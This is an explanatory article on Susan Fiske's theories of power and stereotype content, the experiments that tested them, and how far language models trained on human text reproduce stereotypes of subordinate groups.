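# Susan Fiske's account of how subordinate groups are stereotyped, and whether language models reproduce it

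## Stereotypes, social rank and language models: the background

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. Some of that text describes groups of people from the viewpoint of those who ranked above them, such as employers writing about servants, colonial officials about the colonised, and men about women. Researchers in psychology and computer science have therefore asked whether the models describe subordinate groups the way dominant groups do. Some of these researchers draw on the work of Susan Fiske, an American social psychologist who argued that power leads people to stereotype those below them, and that a group's place in society predicts the traits others assign to it.

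*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from outside the laboratory. In September 2023, Meta introduced AI-powered profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them, Liv, was described as a "proud Black queer momma of two" and produced messages about Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. The profiles went viral in 2025, critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut the profiles down. The episode doesn't show how much of the portrayal came from the underlying model and how much from Meta's instructions.

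### Stereotype, prejudice and discrimination

A stereotype is a belief that members of a social group share certain traits. In *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, Fiske distinguishes stereotypes from prejudice and discrimination. Prejudice is an emotion or evaluation directed at people because of their group, and discrimination is behaviour that advantages or disadvantages them for the same reason. Fiske gives the example of Margaret, an 80-year-old who regularly competes in half-marathons. Someone who assumes that Margaret must be frail holds a stereotype. Someone who thinks badly of her because she is old is prejudiced. If her friends leave her out of a holiday because they fear she will move too slowly, they discriminate.

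Separating stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination is useful when studying language models. A model produces sentences, and sometimes decisions such as a ranking of job applicants, so researchers can look for stereotypes and discrimination in its output. Prejudice in Fiske's sense involves feeling, but researchers can count how often a model describes a group as lazy without settling whether it feels anything.

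Fiske's chapter treats a stereotype as an incorrect belief. The definition above doesn't require the belief to be incorrect, because a researcher testing whether a model has picked up a stereotype only needs to know that people hold it. A stereotype also doesn't have to be hostile. Many people are fond of old people but think they can't manage by themselves.

### Dominant groups, power and status

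A dominant group has more power and status than others in a given society, and a subordinate group has less. Work on language technology sometimes uses "advantaged" and "disadvantaged" instead. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024), for example, describes advantaged groups as those with more resources and authority. Brauer and Bourhis (2006), in *Social power*, treat a group's relative size as a variable distinct from its power and its status. A dominant group can be a small minority, as White South Africans were under apartheid. One person can also belong to a dominant group and a subordinate one, as a White woman in the United States does by race and by gender.

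People stereotype dominant groups too, but with different traits. In the American research that Wang and colleagues review, White men are stereotyped as privileged, arrogant or ambitious, traits that imply a high position even when they are unflattering.

Fiske defines power as control over outcomes that matter to someone else. Status is prestige, or rank in the eyes of others. Fiske, Dupree and colleagues (2016), in *Status, power, and intergroup relations*, describe the two as correlated, with power resting on resources. But a person can have one without much of the other. A rude government clerk, the opening example in Kellogg School of Management's *Power corrupts, especially when it lacks status* (2011), can hold up an application although few people look up to him. Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, gives the opposite example of a professor emeritus, who keeps the respect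 of colleagues but controls very little.

*The Significance of Status* (Markus and Ridgeway, 2022) traces the idea that status is a distinct form of inequality to the sociologist Max Weber. Experiments suggest that status also has effects of its own. In one that Lee describes, researchers assigned 226 adults to four workplace roles that combined high or low power with high or low status, and asked each to write a memo laying off an employee. Other people then read the memos without knowing the writers' roles. They were most likely to find a memo demeaning when its writer had high power but low status.

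The distinction between power and status determines which of Fiske's theories a finding about language models bears on, because one theory concerns power and the other gives status the larger role. If a model rates cleaners as less capable than surgeons, that is a result about status, and it doesn't show what happens when one person has power over another, such as control of their pay.

### Fiske's two theories and Collins's phrase

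Fiske is professor emerita of psychology and public affairs at Princeton. The US Supreme Court cited her expert testimony in a landmark 1989 decision on gender bias, according to Fiske Lab's *Professor Susan T. Fiske*. She is a member of the National Academy of Sciences, which lists her best-known work as ambivalent sexism theory, power-as-control theory and the stereotype content model.

Fiske's theory of power, set out in *Controlling other people* (1993), proposes that powerful people pay too little attention to those below them to see past the stereotype, and that stereotyping in turn helps keep the powerful where they are. The stereotype content model, set out by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), argues that people sort groups by warmth (perceived good intent) and competence (perceived ability to act on one's intentions), and that perceived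 competition and status predict where a group falls. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) summarises both theories for researchers who build and test language software.

A third idea, "controlling images", is often confused with these. The phrase comes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, not from Fiske. In *Black Feminist Thought*, Hill Collins (1990) used it for stock portrayals of Black women that make their subordination look natural. It is easy to confuse with Fiske's title "Controlling Other People", which appeared three years later. The overlap goes beyond the wording, since the text of a 2018 reprint, *Controlling other people* (Fiske, 2018), calls stereotypes "controlling by their very nature". Hill Collins, however, wrote about images that circulate through a culture. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias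 in language software, lists literature, news media and television as the places where they circulate. Fiske's article instead starts from the relation between people who control outcomes and people who depend on them.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) prefer "generative language model" to "large language model", partly because there is no agreed definition of "large". Their term also distinguishes these models, which write text, from text embedding, which turns words into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them.

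A language model first learns from a body of text called a training corpus. For a leading model, the corpus contains trillions of words from web pages, books, forums, encyclopedias and computer code. Developers filter out material such as duplicates and spam, but no one reads the whole corpus. It can include a Victorian novel, a census report, a racist forum thread and an essay attacking that thread, and they usually have no labels showing which of them describes a group fairly.

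Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Training repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

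Suppose that in a training corpus, "she" follows the words "the nurse said that" nine times for every time that "he" does. Averaged over those sentences, the model's penalty is lowest when it gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" a probability of 0.1. The actual share of women among nurses does not affect this result. Next-word prediction therefore pushes a model towards what people wrote, including stereotypes, whether or not it is accurate.

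This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. When given a question, the model may answer or add more questions, because the corpus also contains lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, collect ratings of its answers from people or other models, and adjust it to favour the answers that rate well. For mathematics and programming, they can have a computer check the answers and reward the correct ones. Developers also commonly use this stage to discourage insults and crude generalisations about groups. Human opinion therefore influences the model twice, first through the people who wrote the corpus and then through those who write the examples, rate the answers and choose what to reward.

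Polite answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its stereotypes. An assistant that refuses to say which of two ethnic groups is lazier may have lost the trait association (the statistical link between a group and a trait), or post-training may only have taught it not to answer that question. After post-training, companies can add their own instructions before a conversation begins, such as telling the model to play a character of a given race.

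### What could carry over

Fiske's account covers the content of stereotypes, the social pattern behind them, and the psychological process that produces them. A language model might reproduce any of the three. Fiske and colleagues distinguished content from process in 2002, when they observed that research had emphasised systematic processes and treated the contents of stereotypes as more or less arbitrary. Finding one of the three in a model does not establish the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

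The content of a stereotype is the set of traits people associate with a group. To test whether a model reproduces that content, a researcher needs a record of the stereotypes people hold and a way to compare the model's output with it. Wang and colleagues took two traits, aggression and submissiveness, from earlier research on racial stereotypes in the United States. They had three models (Ministral-14B, Qwen 3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano) play characters of stated races, without telling them to show any stereotypical trait, and gave every character two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. Asian male characters scored higher on submissiveness than White male characters in all three models. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male characters scored higher on aggression than White male characters in the open-weight models, meaning those whose parameters anyone can download, but differences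 in aggression varied from model to model. All three models are small by the standards of 2026, and a questionnaire records how a character describes itself, which may not match how it would behave over weeks of conversation. Still, the submissiveness result is a fairly clean match with a stereotype that scholars had documented among people.

The social pattern is the rule that ties a group's position to its traits, and it can stay the same while the groups and traits change. Fiske reports in *Prejudices in Cultural Contexts* that stereotypes of gender and age are much alike across cultures, whereas those of race, ethnicity and religion vary more. Identifying a rule requires evidence from many groups. One example from human research is *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, which drew on a large sample of undergraduates. Across some forty groups, perceived status correlated with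 perceived competence at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, and perceived competition correlated with warmth at −0.77. *Stereotype Content*, a later summary of the model, presents it as a causal theory in which perceived social structure predicts stereotypes. The correlations are strong, but they cannot by themselves rule out the reverse, that people grant status to groups they already think capable.

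A language model that had copied the traits of forty groups from its corpus, one group at a time, would show the same correlations in its ratings without having learned any general rule. A stricter test would be to describe an invented group, state its status and whether it competes with others, and see whether the model gives it the expected traits.

The psychological process is the hardest of the three to look for, and Devinney (2025) criticizes research on language technology for largely ignoring the social and linguistic mechanisms behind stereotyping. In the 1993 theory, the process works through the attention that powerful people give or don't give to those who depend on them. A language model has no salary or promotion that depends on the people it describes. What engineers call "attention" in these models is a calculation that weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one, and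 it shares only its name with a manager's interest in her staff.

Testing for the process would require experiments that change who holds power and keep everything else fixed. A researcher could give a model the same employee's file twice, telling it to play her manager once and her assistant once, and check whether it uses less of the file when judging her as the manager. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because training corpora contain a good deal of writing by managers, and a model could imitate their inattention without having their reasons for it.

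## How power leads people to stereotype subordinates

Fiske's 1993 theory centres on managers' inattention to their staff. She contrasted this with how closely people without power attend to those who control their outcomes.

### Why dependence makes people pay attention

The theory builds on the continuum model, Fiske and Steven Neuberg's 1990 account of how people form impressions. Goodwin (1993) explains the model in *Impression formation in asymmetrical power relationships*, a master's thesis that Fiske supervised. People start by placing a stranger in a category, such as a race or an occupation, because that takes almost no effort. If they hold a stereotype of the category, it comes to mind and influences what they notice next. They can go further and judge the stranger by his or her own attributes, which psychologists call individuation, but this takes time and people rarely do this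 without a reason.

Depending on someone is one such reason. Goodwin gives the example of an A student and a C student who must prepare a class presentation together. Each student's mark depends on the other, so both gain from learning how the other works. If the C student learns that the A student is rushed and superficial, he may decide to do most of the project himself. Surprising facts are the most useful, because he already expected the ones that fit the stereotype. In experiments Goodwin reviews, people whose rewards depended on a partner spent longer on information that contradicted their expectations and drew more conclusions from it about the partner's character.

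Those experiments made two people depend on each other equally. Power in Fiske's sense makes the dependence one-sided. An employee has good reason to study the boss who sets her pay, and Fiske expected subordinates to form complex impressions that might depart from the stereotype. The boss doesn't need to study the employee, because she doesn't control his outcomes. He may also be unable to, because he has too much else to attend to. In *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, Overbeck and Park (2001) explain this overload by noting that a boss probably has many employees, while each employee probably has one boss. A boss with a strong need for dominance may also not want to study his employees. Overbeck and Park attribute this partly to who ends up in charge, since dominant people may both seek power and stereotype more readily.

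These reasons call for different remedies. If a boss neglects his employees because nothing he wants depends on them, the company could tie part of his bonus to how they fare. If he is overloaded, giving him fewer people to manage would help. Neither measure would do much about a boss who likes dominating people.

Goodwin's thesis proposed that powerful people would still judge subordinates as individuals if they had to answer to someone else for their decisions, or if something reminded them of their own values, such as fairness.

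### Stereotyping by default and by design

Fiske and her colleagues developed the theory in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (Goodwin et al., 2000), which distinguishes two ways in which powerful people stereotype subordinates. They stereotype by default when they ignore information that contradicts the stereotype, and by design when they seek out information that confirms it.

Suppose a manager reads the file of a 61-year-old programmer, which mentions that he learned two new programming languages last year and that he asked for help with the new phone system. Skimming past the programming languages would be stereotyping by default, while dwelling on the request for help would be stereotyping by design. Either could leave the manager thinking of him as an old man who can't keep up.

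Researchers can test this distinction by measuring how long people attend to information. Stereotyping by default should mean less time spent on information that contradicts the stereotype, and stereotyping by design should mean more time spent on information that confirms it. The distinction also reveals a gap in the 1993 theory. Having no need or no time to pay attention explains why people neglect information, but not why they would spend extra time on it, so stereotyping by design needs another motive. Fiske's claim that stereotyping is itself a form of control, which maintains and justifies the status quo, offers a possible one.

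### Four experiments on powerful perceivers

In the first of four studies by Goodwin and colleagues, participants judged applicants for an internship. According to Overbeck and Park, the powerful participants believed they had 30% control over the decision to hire high-school interns, and the others believed they had none. Two of the application files contained information stereotypical of Hispanic people.

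Goodwin's thesis describes an earlier run of the internship experiment in more detail. An experimenter posed as a consultant helping a city decide which high-school students to keep in its internship programme. Each folder held an application form and six comments on postcards, supposedly from people who had worked with the applicant. Three comments used traits stereotypical of Anglo-Americans, such as ambitious or efficient, and three used traits stereotypical of Hispanic people, such as loud or unreliable. The applicant's name and school activities indicated her ethnicity. Participants read each postcard aloud and said whatever came to mind, and Goodwin timed their responses.

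Overbeck and Park report that in the published study, the powerful participants gave relatively more attention to stereotype-confirming information than the others did, which fits stereotyping by design. Goodwin and colleagues had also predicted that the effect of power on attention to each kind of information would depend on a third factor, but this three-way interaction didn't appear. In the thesis, the third factor was a sense of responsibility. Half of the participants first filled in a questionnaire on humanitarian and egalitarian values, which Goodwin expected to make the powerful ones more careful.

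The earlier run makes the published result look less secure. Goodwin analysed data from 51 students and found that they didn't distinguish between confirming and contradicting information. Power reduced attention to everything among students who hadn't filled in the questionnaire and increased attention among those who had. Goodwin pointed out that this comparison was flawed because the other group hadn't filled in any questionnaire, so something else about the instructions could have caused the difference. Power did affect how much the ratings of Anglo applicants varied. Powerful students gave the most uniform ratings without the questionnaire (a variance of about 17) and the most varied ratings with it (about 58). Goodwin found no such effect for Hispanic applicants, which fits poorly with a theory about how people see subordinate groups.

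The thesis also shows that the researchers' expectations changed. Goodwin had predicted that power would reduce attention to information that contradicts stereotypes, a pattern called stereotyping by default. The published Study 1 instead found extra attention to information that confirms them. This finding is compatible with the prediction, but it deserves more caution than an effect the researchers had predicted exactly.

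Study 2, which also appears in Goodwin's thesis, replaced power with trait dominance, the personal desire to control others. Goodwin selected students who had scored in the top or bottom 30% on a dominance questionnaire and gave them the internship task without saying how much influence they would have. She reasoned that dominant people would assume they were in charge unless told otherwise. In the final sample of 56, the highly dominant students spent more time on confirming than on contradicting information, while the low-dominance students showed no difference. The result was statistically borderline (*p* = .05).

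The students' comments on the postcards were harder to reconcile with the theory. The dominant students elaborated more on the confirming traits, as expected. But they also tended to draw more conclusions about an applicant's character from the contradicting traits, a habit that earlier research had associated with individuation. Goodwin had no clear explanation. This time the other participants filled out a proper control questionnaire, and the questionnaire about values had no effect on attention. Because dominance is a trait the students already had, Study 2 bears mainly on Fiske's claim that some powerful people don't want to attend to their subordinates, and it can't show what happens to an ordinary person who gets a promotion.

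Study 3 gave each participant three roles at once, with different amounts of power. Comparing the same person across roles can remove much of the noise, because her reading speed and opinions stay the same. Unfortunately, the published result uses only the first target, the first person each participant read about. This discards most of the within-person comparisons that are the reason to use this design.

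Power also didn't change participants' impression ratings in Studies 1 to 3. If a manager spends a few more seconds reading that an applicant is loud but gives her the same rating everyone else does, the extra attention hasn't hurt her. Small differences in attention might add up in a longer relationship, but these experiments didn't test that.

Study 4 did find an effect on judgments. Participants first rated how much they liked different college majors and personality traits. They then learned the major and traits of four people who would be either their assistants or their bosses. As Overbeck and Park describe the results, participants in the assistant role based their liking for the four people almost entirely on traits, while those in the boss role gave about equal weight to traits and majors. This is fairly direct evidence that power makes people rely more on categories. But the categories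 were college majors, and a boss who prefers one major to another isn't drawing on beliefs about a subordinate group.

### When powerful people paid more attention

Overbeck and Park doubted the theory's central claim. They argued that people typically reach powerful positions by showing competence and dedication, and that they feel responsible for those they lead. Powerful people also have to meet the expectations of their role. If a chief executive ignores these expectations, her subordinates may stop complying or the board may remove her. A boss needs to know about her staff to do her job well, so Overbeck and Park thought it would be surprising if most bosses relied on stereotypes.

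Overbeck and Park also objected to measuring how long people spend on a piece of information, because someone who spends longer on it won't necessarily remember it, believe it or conclude anything from it about a person's character. They therefore tested whether participants could remember what each person had said and tell one person from another.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to play a professor or a student in what looked like a live email exchange, though a computer sent all the replies. They analysed data from 82 participants. Each participant dealt with four simulated people in the opposite role, three times each. The students made requests, such as a meeting about an assignment, and the professors could grant or refuse them. Each message participants received contained one detail that mattered to the request and one that didn't. For example,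 one sender had left an assignment until the last minute and had once been on the amateur golf circuit. Each sender also had a distinct personality: irresponsible, rigid, competent or unintelligent.

The professors did much better on the memory tests. On average, they recalled 5.76 of the 12 relevant details with the right name attached, while the students recalled 1.59. They were also better at recognising who had which personality. They rated the senders as less alike than the students did, and could tell which pairs really were similar.

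Overbeck and Park saw two other possible explanations. Undergraduates might find playing a professor more interesting than playing a student. The professors also had to understand each message to answer it, while the students could stop thinking once they had their reply. In the second experiment, the 84 participants included in the analysis played judges or attorneys, roles none of them had held. The attorneys also had to summarise each reply and write down what they would do next. The judges still remembered more, although the difference in similarity ratings was no longer statistically significant.

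The third experiment added office work, so participants received six memos about running the court as well as six emails from three people. The judges had to make the decisions in the memos, such as whether to hear family cases only on Tuesdays and Thursdays after a judge retired. The attorneys only had to read and summarise the memos. Overbeck and Park analysed data from 86 participants. The table gives the average number of relevant details that participants recalled and, in a separate test, matched to the right sender.

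| Experiment by Overbeck and Park | Recalled: powerful / powerless | Matched to sender: powerful / powerless | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Professors and students | 5.76 / 1.59 | 8.48 / 4.68 | 12 |
| 2. Judges and attorneys | 5.34 / 2.55 | 8.34 / 6.28 | 12 |
| 3. Judges and attorneys, with memos | 4.65 / 3.56 | 5.14 / 5.07 | 6 |

With the memos, the judges still recalled more of what people had written, but they were no better than the attorneys at matching it to the person. On the similarity ratings, the attorneys were better than the judges at seeing which people were alike. Overbeck and Park thought that real managers could also remember what has gone on in the office but lose track of who did what.

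The memos gave the judges more to do, which resembles the overload Fiske describes. Overbeck and Park checked this in another study by having participants rehearse digits, which loaded their memory but was unrelated to their role. The powerful participants kept their advantage. Overbeck and Park concluded that extra work draws attention away from subordinates when it is an important part of the powerful person's job. On this view, a boss who doesn't know her staff may have the capacity to learn about them but be using it on the budget.

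The third experiment also supported their objection to timing. The judges spent about 231 seconds reading and writing each email, while the attorneys spent about 562, yet the judges remembered more. The time that participants spent reading the emails also didn't correlate with how well they told people apart. These results weaken the evidence from the internship task but don't invalidate it, because Goodwin and colleagues compared the time that people spent on two kinds of information, and the total time spent on an email doesn't show which information the person focused on.

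Overbeck and Park's results are a problem for both halves of Fiske's theory, which predicts that the powerless participants would pay more attention than the powerful ones. But the powerless participants had little to gain by paying attention in this exercise. Knowing the professor could help them phrase a request more cleverly, as Overbeck and Park point out, but the professor's decision was final and the contact lasted only three emails. An employee who works for the same boss for years has a stronger motive to learn when that boss is in a good mood.

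A more serious limitation is that Overbeck and Park gave participants no social group on which to base their judgments, as they acknowledged. A manager could remember what each woman on her team had said and still think of women as indecisive. The experiments show that power doesn't always make people inattentive, but they can't show whether attentive bosses stereotype.

Other research that Overbeck and Park cite also complicates the theory. In experiments by Ric (1997), people who had lost their sense of control relied more on stereotypes than those who hadn't, which suggests that powerlessness can increase stereotyping as well. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found that reminders of power led some people to distribute rewards selfishly, but not those who cared about others' needs in their relationships. The effects of power may thus depend partly on the powerful person's existing goals.

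### Power over others and freedom from others

In *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) proposed that there are two kinds of power, social power over other people and personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. A head nurse has a good deal of social power but depends on her staff to get through a shift. Someone living on a large inheritance may have no power over anyone and still not need to please anybody. They argued that the two kinds of power have opposite associations with independence and should therefore have opposite effects on stereotyping. In an experiment and a large field study, they reported that social power was associated with less stereotyping and personal power with more.

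Fiske's theory involves both social and personal power. She defines power as control over outcomes that matter to someone else, which is close to social power, and social power reduced stereotyping in this research. But her first reason why the powerful pay little attention to subordinates, that they don't need them, describes personal power. Many bosses have both kinds, so the two are hard to separate in everyday experience.

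This could explain some of the disagreement between the earlier experiments. In the internship task, participants had a say over applicants they would never meet or need. In the email exercise, participants dealt with the same people repeatedly and had to answer them to do the job. Both groups had control over others, but the internship judges were freer to ignore the people they controlled. No experiment described here varied that freedom alone, so the explanation is still a guess.

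Ten years later, Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated the experiment with 295 participants instead of 113. Social power again produced less stereotyping than personal power, but the effects were considerably smaller than in the original, and neither kind of power differed significantly from the control condition. This last result is the more important problem for Fiske's theory. The difference between the two kinds of power could arise because personal power increases stereotyping, because social power reduces it, or both. Without a clear difference from the control condition, the experiment can't show whether power makes anyone stereotype more than usual.

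Mayiwar and Lai also failed to replicate the effects on behavioural approach, the tendency to pursue rewards and take action. The original researchers had expected both kinds of power to increase it. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their study as the only recorded replication of the 2009 paper and classes the outcome as mixed.

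The original team disagreed with that reading. In *Social and Personal Power*, an invited commentary on the replication, they concluded that the new results "largely support ours", because recalling social power and recalling personal power had again led to different levels of stereotyping. They attributed the smaller effect to an unreliable measure, and random error does tend to make a real effect look smaller. They also noted that the data were still consistent with medium-sized effects. They attributed the lack of effects on behavioural approach to a change in the instructions.

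The argument about measurement is reasonable, but it doesn't support the original estimate, because a measure too noisy to rule out a medium-sized effect is also too noisy to establish one. The difference between social and personal power appeared twice in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

Another difficulty is that participants in the experiment only recall an occasion when they had power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, found that the effects of such tasks depend on how easily the memory comes to mind, and suggested that this matters for whether the results replicate. Someone who struggles to think of a time when she was in charge may not finish the task feeling powerful, which could explain a weak replication. This also makes the method a poor substitute for studying people who run a department every day.

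*The effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions of social perception* (2023), a later experiment with 377 participants, measured stereotypes of rich and poor people on warmth and competence, the two dimensions of Fiske's other theory. Personal power made participants' judgments of warmth more stereotypical, and social power did the same for competence. If these results hold up, the 2009 paper's suggestion that social power reduces stereotyping is too simple, and a study that measures only warmth or only competence could easily miss an effect on the other.

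### Managers and their staff

Most of this evidence comes from people who held power only during an experiment, or only remembered holding it. Guinote and Phillips (2010), in *Power can increase stereotyping*, studied real managers and subordinates in the hotel industry. The participants received information about a person from their own group or another group, some of it consistent with a stereotype and some not. They then judged whether the person was suitable for a job that either fit the stereotype or didn't.

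The subordinates paid more attention than the managers did to the person's individual attributes and to social information in general. When the person was from another group, only the managers' judgments of suitability depended on whether the job fit the stereotype. These results are close to what Fiske's theory predicts, and they include the effect on judgment that was missing from Studies 1 to 3 of Goodwin and colleagues. Unlike Study 4, this study also involved social groups.

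Unlike the laboratory experiments, the hotel study did not assign people to their roles at random, which weakens its evidence that power causes stereotyping. Managers may be older than their staff, have done more hiring, or have been more inclined to stereotype before they were promoted. The last possibility would fit Fiske's suggestion about dominant people, but it would mean that power attracted people who already stereotyped rather than causing them to do so.

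Reviews of the wider literature tend to support Fiske's account. Brauer and Bourhis concluded in 2006 that people with power stereotype others more and judge them more negatively. In the research they reviewed, members of powerful groups also behaved in more varied ways, but observers exaggerated the variety. Powerful groups therefore seem like collections of individuals partly because their members have more freedom to act like individuals. This effect depends on the power of the group being observed, so it can occur even when the observer has no power.

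Georgesen and Harris (1998) combined the results of many studies of power and performance evaluations in a meta-analysis. They found an average correlation of 0.29 between having power and evaluating others negatively, which is moderate by the standards of social psychology. But a harsh evaluation isn't necessarily evidence of stereotyping, because a boss who gives low marks may be applying the same unfair standard to everyone, whatever their group. The estimate also predates most of the experiments described here, including those by Overbeck and Park.

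### How much of the theory stands

The general claim that power makes people stereotype their subordinates is too strong. Overbeck and Park twice found that powerful people paid more attention than powerless ones, and in the best test of social and personal power, neither differed clearly from having no power. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that powerful people tend to fall back on categories when they can make decisions about others without needing to know them. The internship judges, the bosses in Study 4, and the hotel managers judging a stranger were all in roughly that position.

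The best supported of Fiske's three reasons is that powerful people don't need to attend to their subordinates, provided that "need" includes the demands of the job. The professors and judges in the email exercise didn't depend on their subordinates, but they had to answer them, which seems to have been enough to make them attentive. Overload looks weaker as a general explanation, because rehearsing digits made little difference, while making decisions about running the court did. The evidence on dominance is mainly one borderline result with 56 students.

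There is less evidence for stereotyping by design than its place in the theory suggests. The extra attention to information that confirms a stereotype appeared in the published internship study and among dominant students, but not in the earlier run. The internship study is worth repeating with a much larger sample, a plan fixed in advance, and a real social group. Participants should also have to make a decision that affects the applicants, because attention alone has proved a poor guide to how people judge.

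Even if the theory is right about attention, it can't explain what the stereotypes contain. A manager who pays little attention to her staff will fall back on whatever she already believes about their group. Her inattention doesn't determine whether she believes they are kind but slow, or clever but untrustworthy.

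## Which traits subordinate groups are assigned, and why

The beliefs a manager falls back on about a group are usually widely shared. In 2002, Fiske and colleagues tried to explain where the content of these beliefs comes from. Psychologists had been recording stereotypes since at least 1933, when Katz and Braly gave college students a checklist of traits to match to ethnic and national groups. Later researchers repeated the study at Princeton about every 20 years and found that the stereotypes had mostly become more favourable and less uniform. But these researchers had no principle for predicting which traits a group receives.

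Most psychologists followed Gordon Allport in treating prejudice as plain dislike, so they counted only unflattering stereotypes as signs of it. Fiske and colleagues argued that many stereotypes mix flattering and unflattering traits, and that the flattering ones can help keep a group subordinate.

### Intent and ability

The stereotype content model starts from the idea that people want to know what a stranger intends towards them (warmth) and whether he can carry it out (competence). Competence matters as well as intent because a skilful pickpocket is more of a threat than a clumsy one, and a kind passer-by who can't swim is little help to someone who is drowning. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, argue that anyone who lives among other people needs to know both, so the two dimensions should appear in every culture.

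They also point out that psychologists had found much the same pair under other names, such as communion and agency. In a study they review, Abele and Wojciszke (2007) had participants rate 300 trait words on several of these constructs. Two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variation, so the labels clearly overlap. But the researchers chose what participants rated, so the result can't show that people think about groups in only these two ways.

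Fiske and colleagues predicted that high-status groups would seem competent, because people tend to read others' circumstances as a sign of their character and many like to believe that people get what they deserve. They also considered the alternative that a resentful public could see the people at the top as stupid, and decide that they had inherited their position or cheated their way into it. They expected competition to make a group seem less warm, because if its gain looks like one's own loss, its intentions look hostile.

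Together, the predictions define four kinds of group, each of which evokes a different emotion. The examples come from Fiske and colleagues. In psychology, an "in-group" is a group that a person belongs to.

| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Low status, not competitive. Pity and sympathy. Elderly people, disabled people, housewives | High status, not competitive. Pride and admiration. The in-group and its close allies |
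| **Low warmth** | Low status, competitive. Contempt, disgust, anger and resentment. Welfare recipients, poor people | High status, competitive. Envy and jealousy. Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists |

Stereotypes are paternalistic when they portray a group as warm but incompetent, envious when they portray it as competent but cold, and contemptuous when they portray it as neither warm nor competent.

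### Why people pity some subordinate groups and despise others

Most Americans see both elderly people and welfare recipients as low in status, so the model predicts low competence ratings for both. It predicts lower warmth ratings for welfare recipients because people see them as competitors who take something from everyone else. Fiske and colleagues mean competition for resources, not rank. A taxpayer who thinks she is paying for benefits will see the people who receive them as working against her.

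How people perceive a group matters more here than how much public money it receives. Retired people also receive a good deal of public money, yet American respondents rated elderly people as less competitive than 65% of the other groups (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005, *This Old Stereotype*).

They also review experiments suggesting that blame is one reason for the split. People pity someone who caught AIDS from a blood transfusion or lost everything in a natural disaster, but feel less pity if the cause was drug use or gambling. Blame and competition often go together, since someone who thinks a man is poor through his own fault will probably also resent paying for him. The 2002 surveys measured competition but not blame, so they can't show which matters more.

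The paternalistic stereotype is much older than these surveys. Fiske and colleagues note that defenders of European colonialism and American slavery portrayed non-White people as warm, simple folk who needed guidance from a superior culture. They cite this history against the suggestion that people now say something nice about every group only because egalitarian norms require it.

### Ratings of 23 groups

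To choose groups for Study 1, Fiske and colleagues asked 31 people in Massachusetts to list the types of people that society sorts into groups. They added some groups of theoretical interest, for a total of 23. Then 73 students and 38 other adults, mostly friends or relatives of students, rated every group on a five-point scale "as viewed by American society". They rated the group's competence on traits such as intelligence and confidence, and its warmth on traits such as sincerity and good nature. They rated its status on jobs, economic success and education. For competition, they rated whether special breaks, power or resources for the group would leave less for "people like me".

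The researchers then used cluster analysis, which puts items with similar scores together. Rich people, Asians, Jews, feminists, businesswomen, Black professionals and northerners formed a cluster rated competent but cold in both samples. Elderly people, blind people and housewives were rated warm but incompetent. Poor Whites, poor Blacks and welfare recipients were rated low on both dimensions.

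Some subordinate groups fell into different clusters depending on who answered. The students put house cleaners and disabled people with the warm but incompetent groups, while the other adults put them with the poor. The line between pitied and despised groups was therefore not very firm, even among people from the same part of Massachusetts.

No cluster in Study 1 was rated both warm and competent, but the list contained hardly any groups the respondents would have regarded as their own. In Study 2, another 148 students rated a list that included such groups, and Christians, middle-class people, students, White people and women formed a cluster that scored high on both traits.

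The predictions about social position also did well. Across the 23 groups in Study 1, average status and average competence correlated at 0.98 among the students and 0.97 among the other adults. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 and −0.53. (The article's running text mistakenly repeats the status figures for competition, but its table has the right ones.)

Study 3 gives the clearest example because the article reports average scores for each group. Five samples, ranging from students in Colorado to retired people in Florida and Illinois, rated six groups. Rich people averaged 4.34 on competence and 2.48 on warmth, while housewives averaged 3.06 and 3.94. According to the model, the ratings differ because rich people seem successful and a threat to others' share, whereas a housewife has little status of her own and doesn't compete for anyone's job.

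Housewives scored 3.06 on competence, just above the middle of the scale, so "incompetent" is a strong word for them. Respondents thought society sees housewives as less competent than rich people and as more warm than competent. Welfare recipients did score low, with 1.86 on competence and 2.42 on warmth. They too scored higher on warmth than on competence, so a researcher can't identify a paternalistic stereotype from that gap alone and also has to check that the warmth score is high.

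### The weaker link between competition and warmth

All of these correlations compare averages for whole groups. Fiske and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each respondent and then averaged them, to show how well the pattern holds within individual people's answers.

| Sample | Status and competence: across groups / within individuals | Competition and warmth: across groups / within individuals |
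|---|---|---|
| Study 1, students | 0.98 / 0.83 | −0.68 / −0.22 |
| Study 1, other adults | 0.97 / 0.64 | −0.53 / −0.11 |
| Study 2, students | 0.98 / 0.88 | −0.64 / −0.31 |
| Study 3, five samples | 0.97 / 0.87 | −0.69 / −0.36 |

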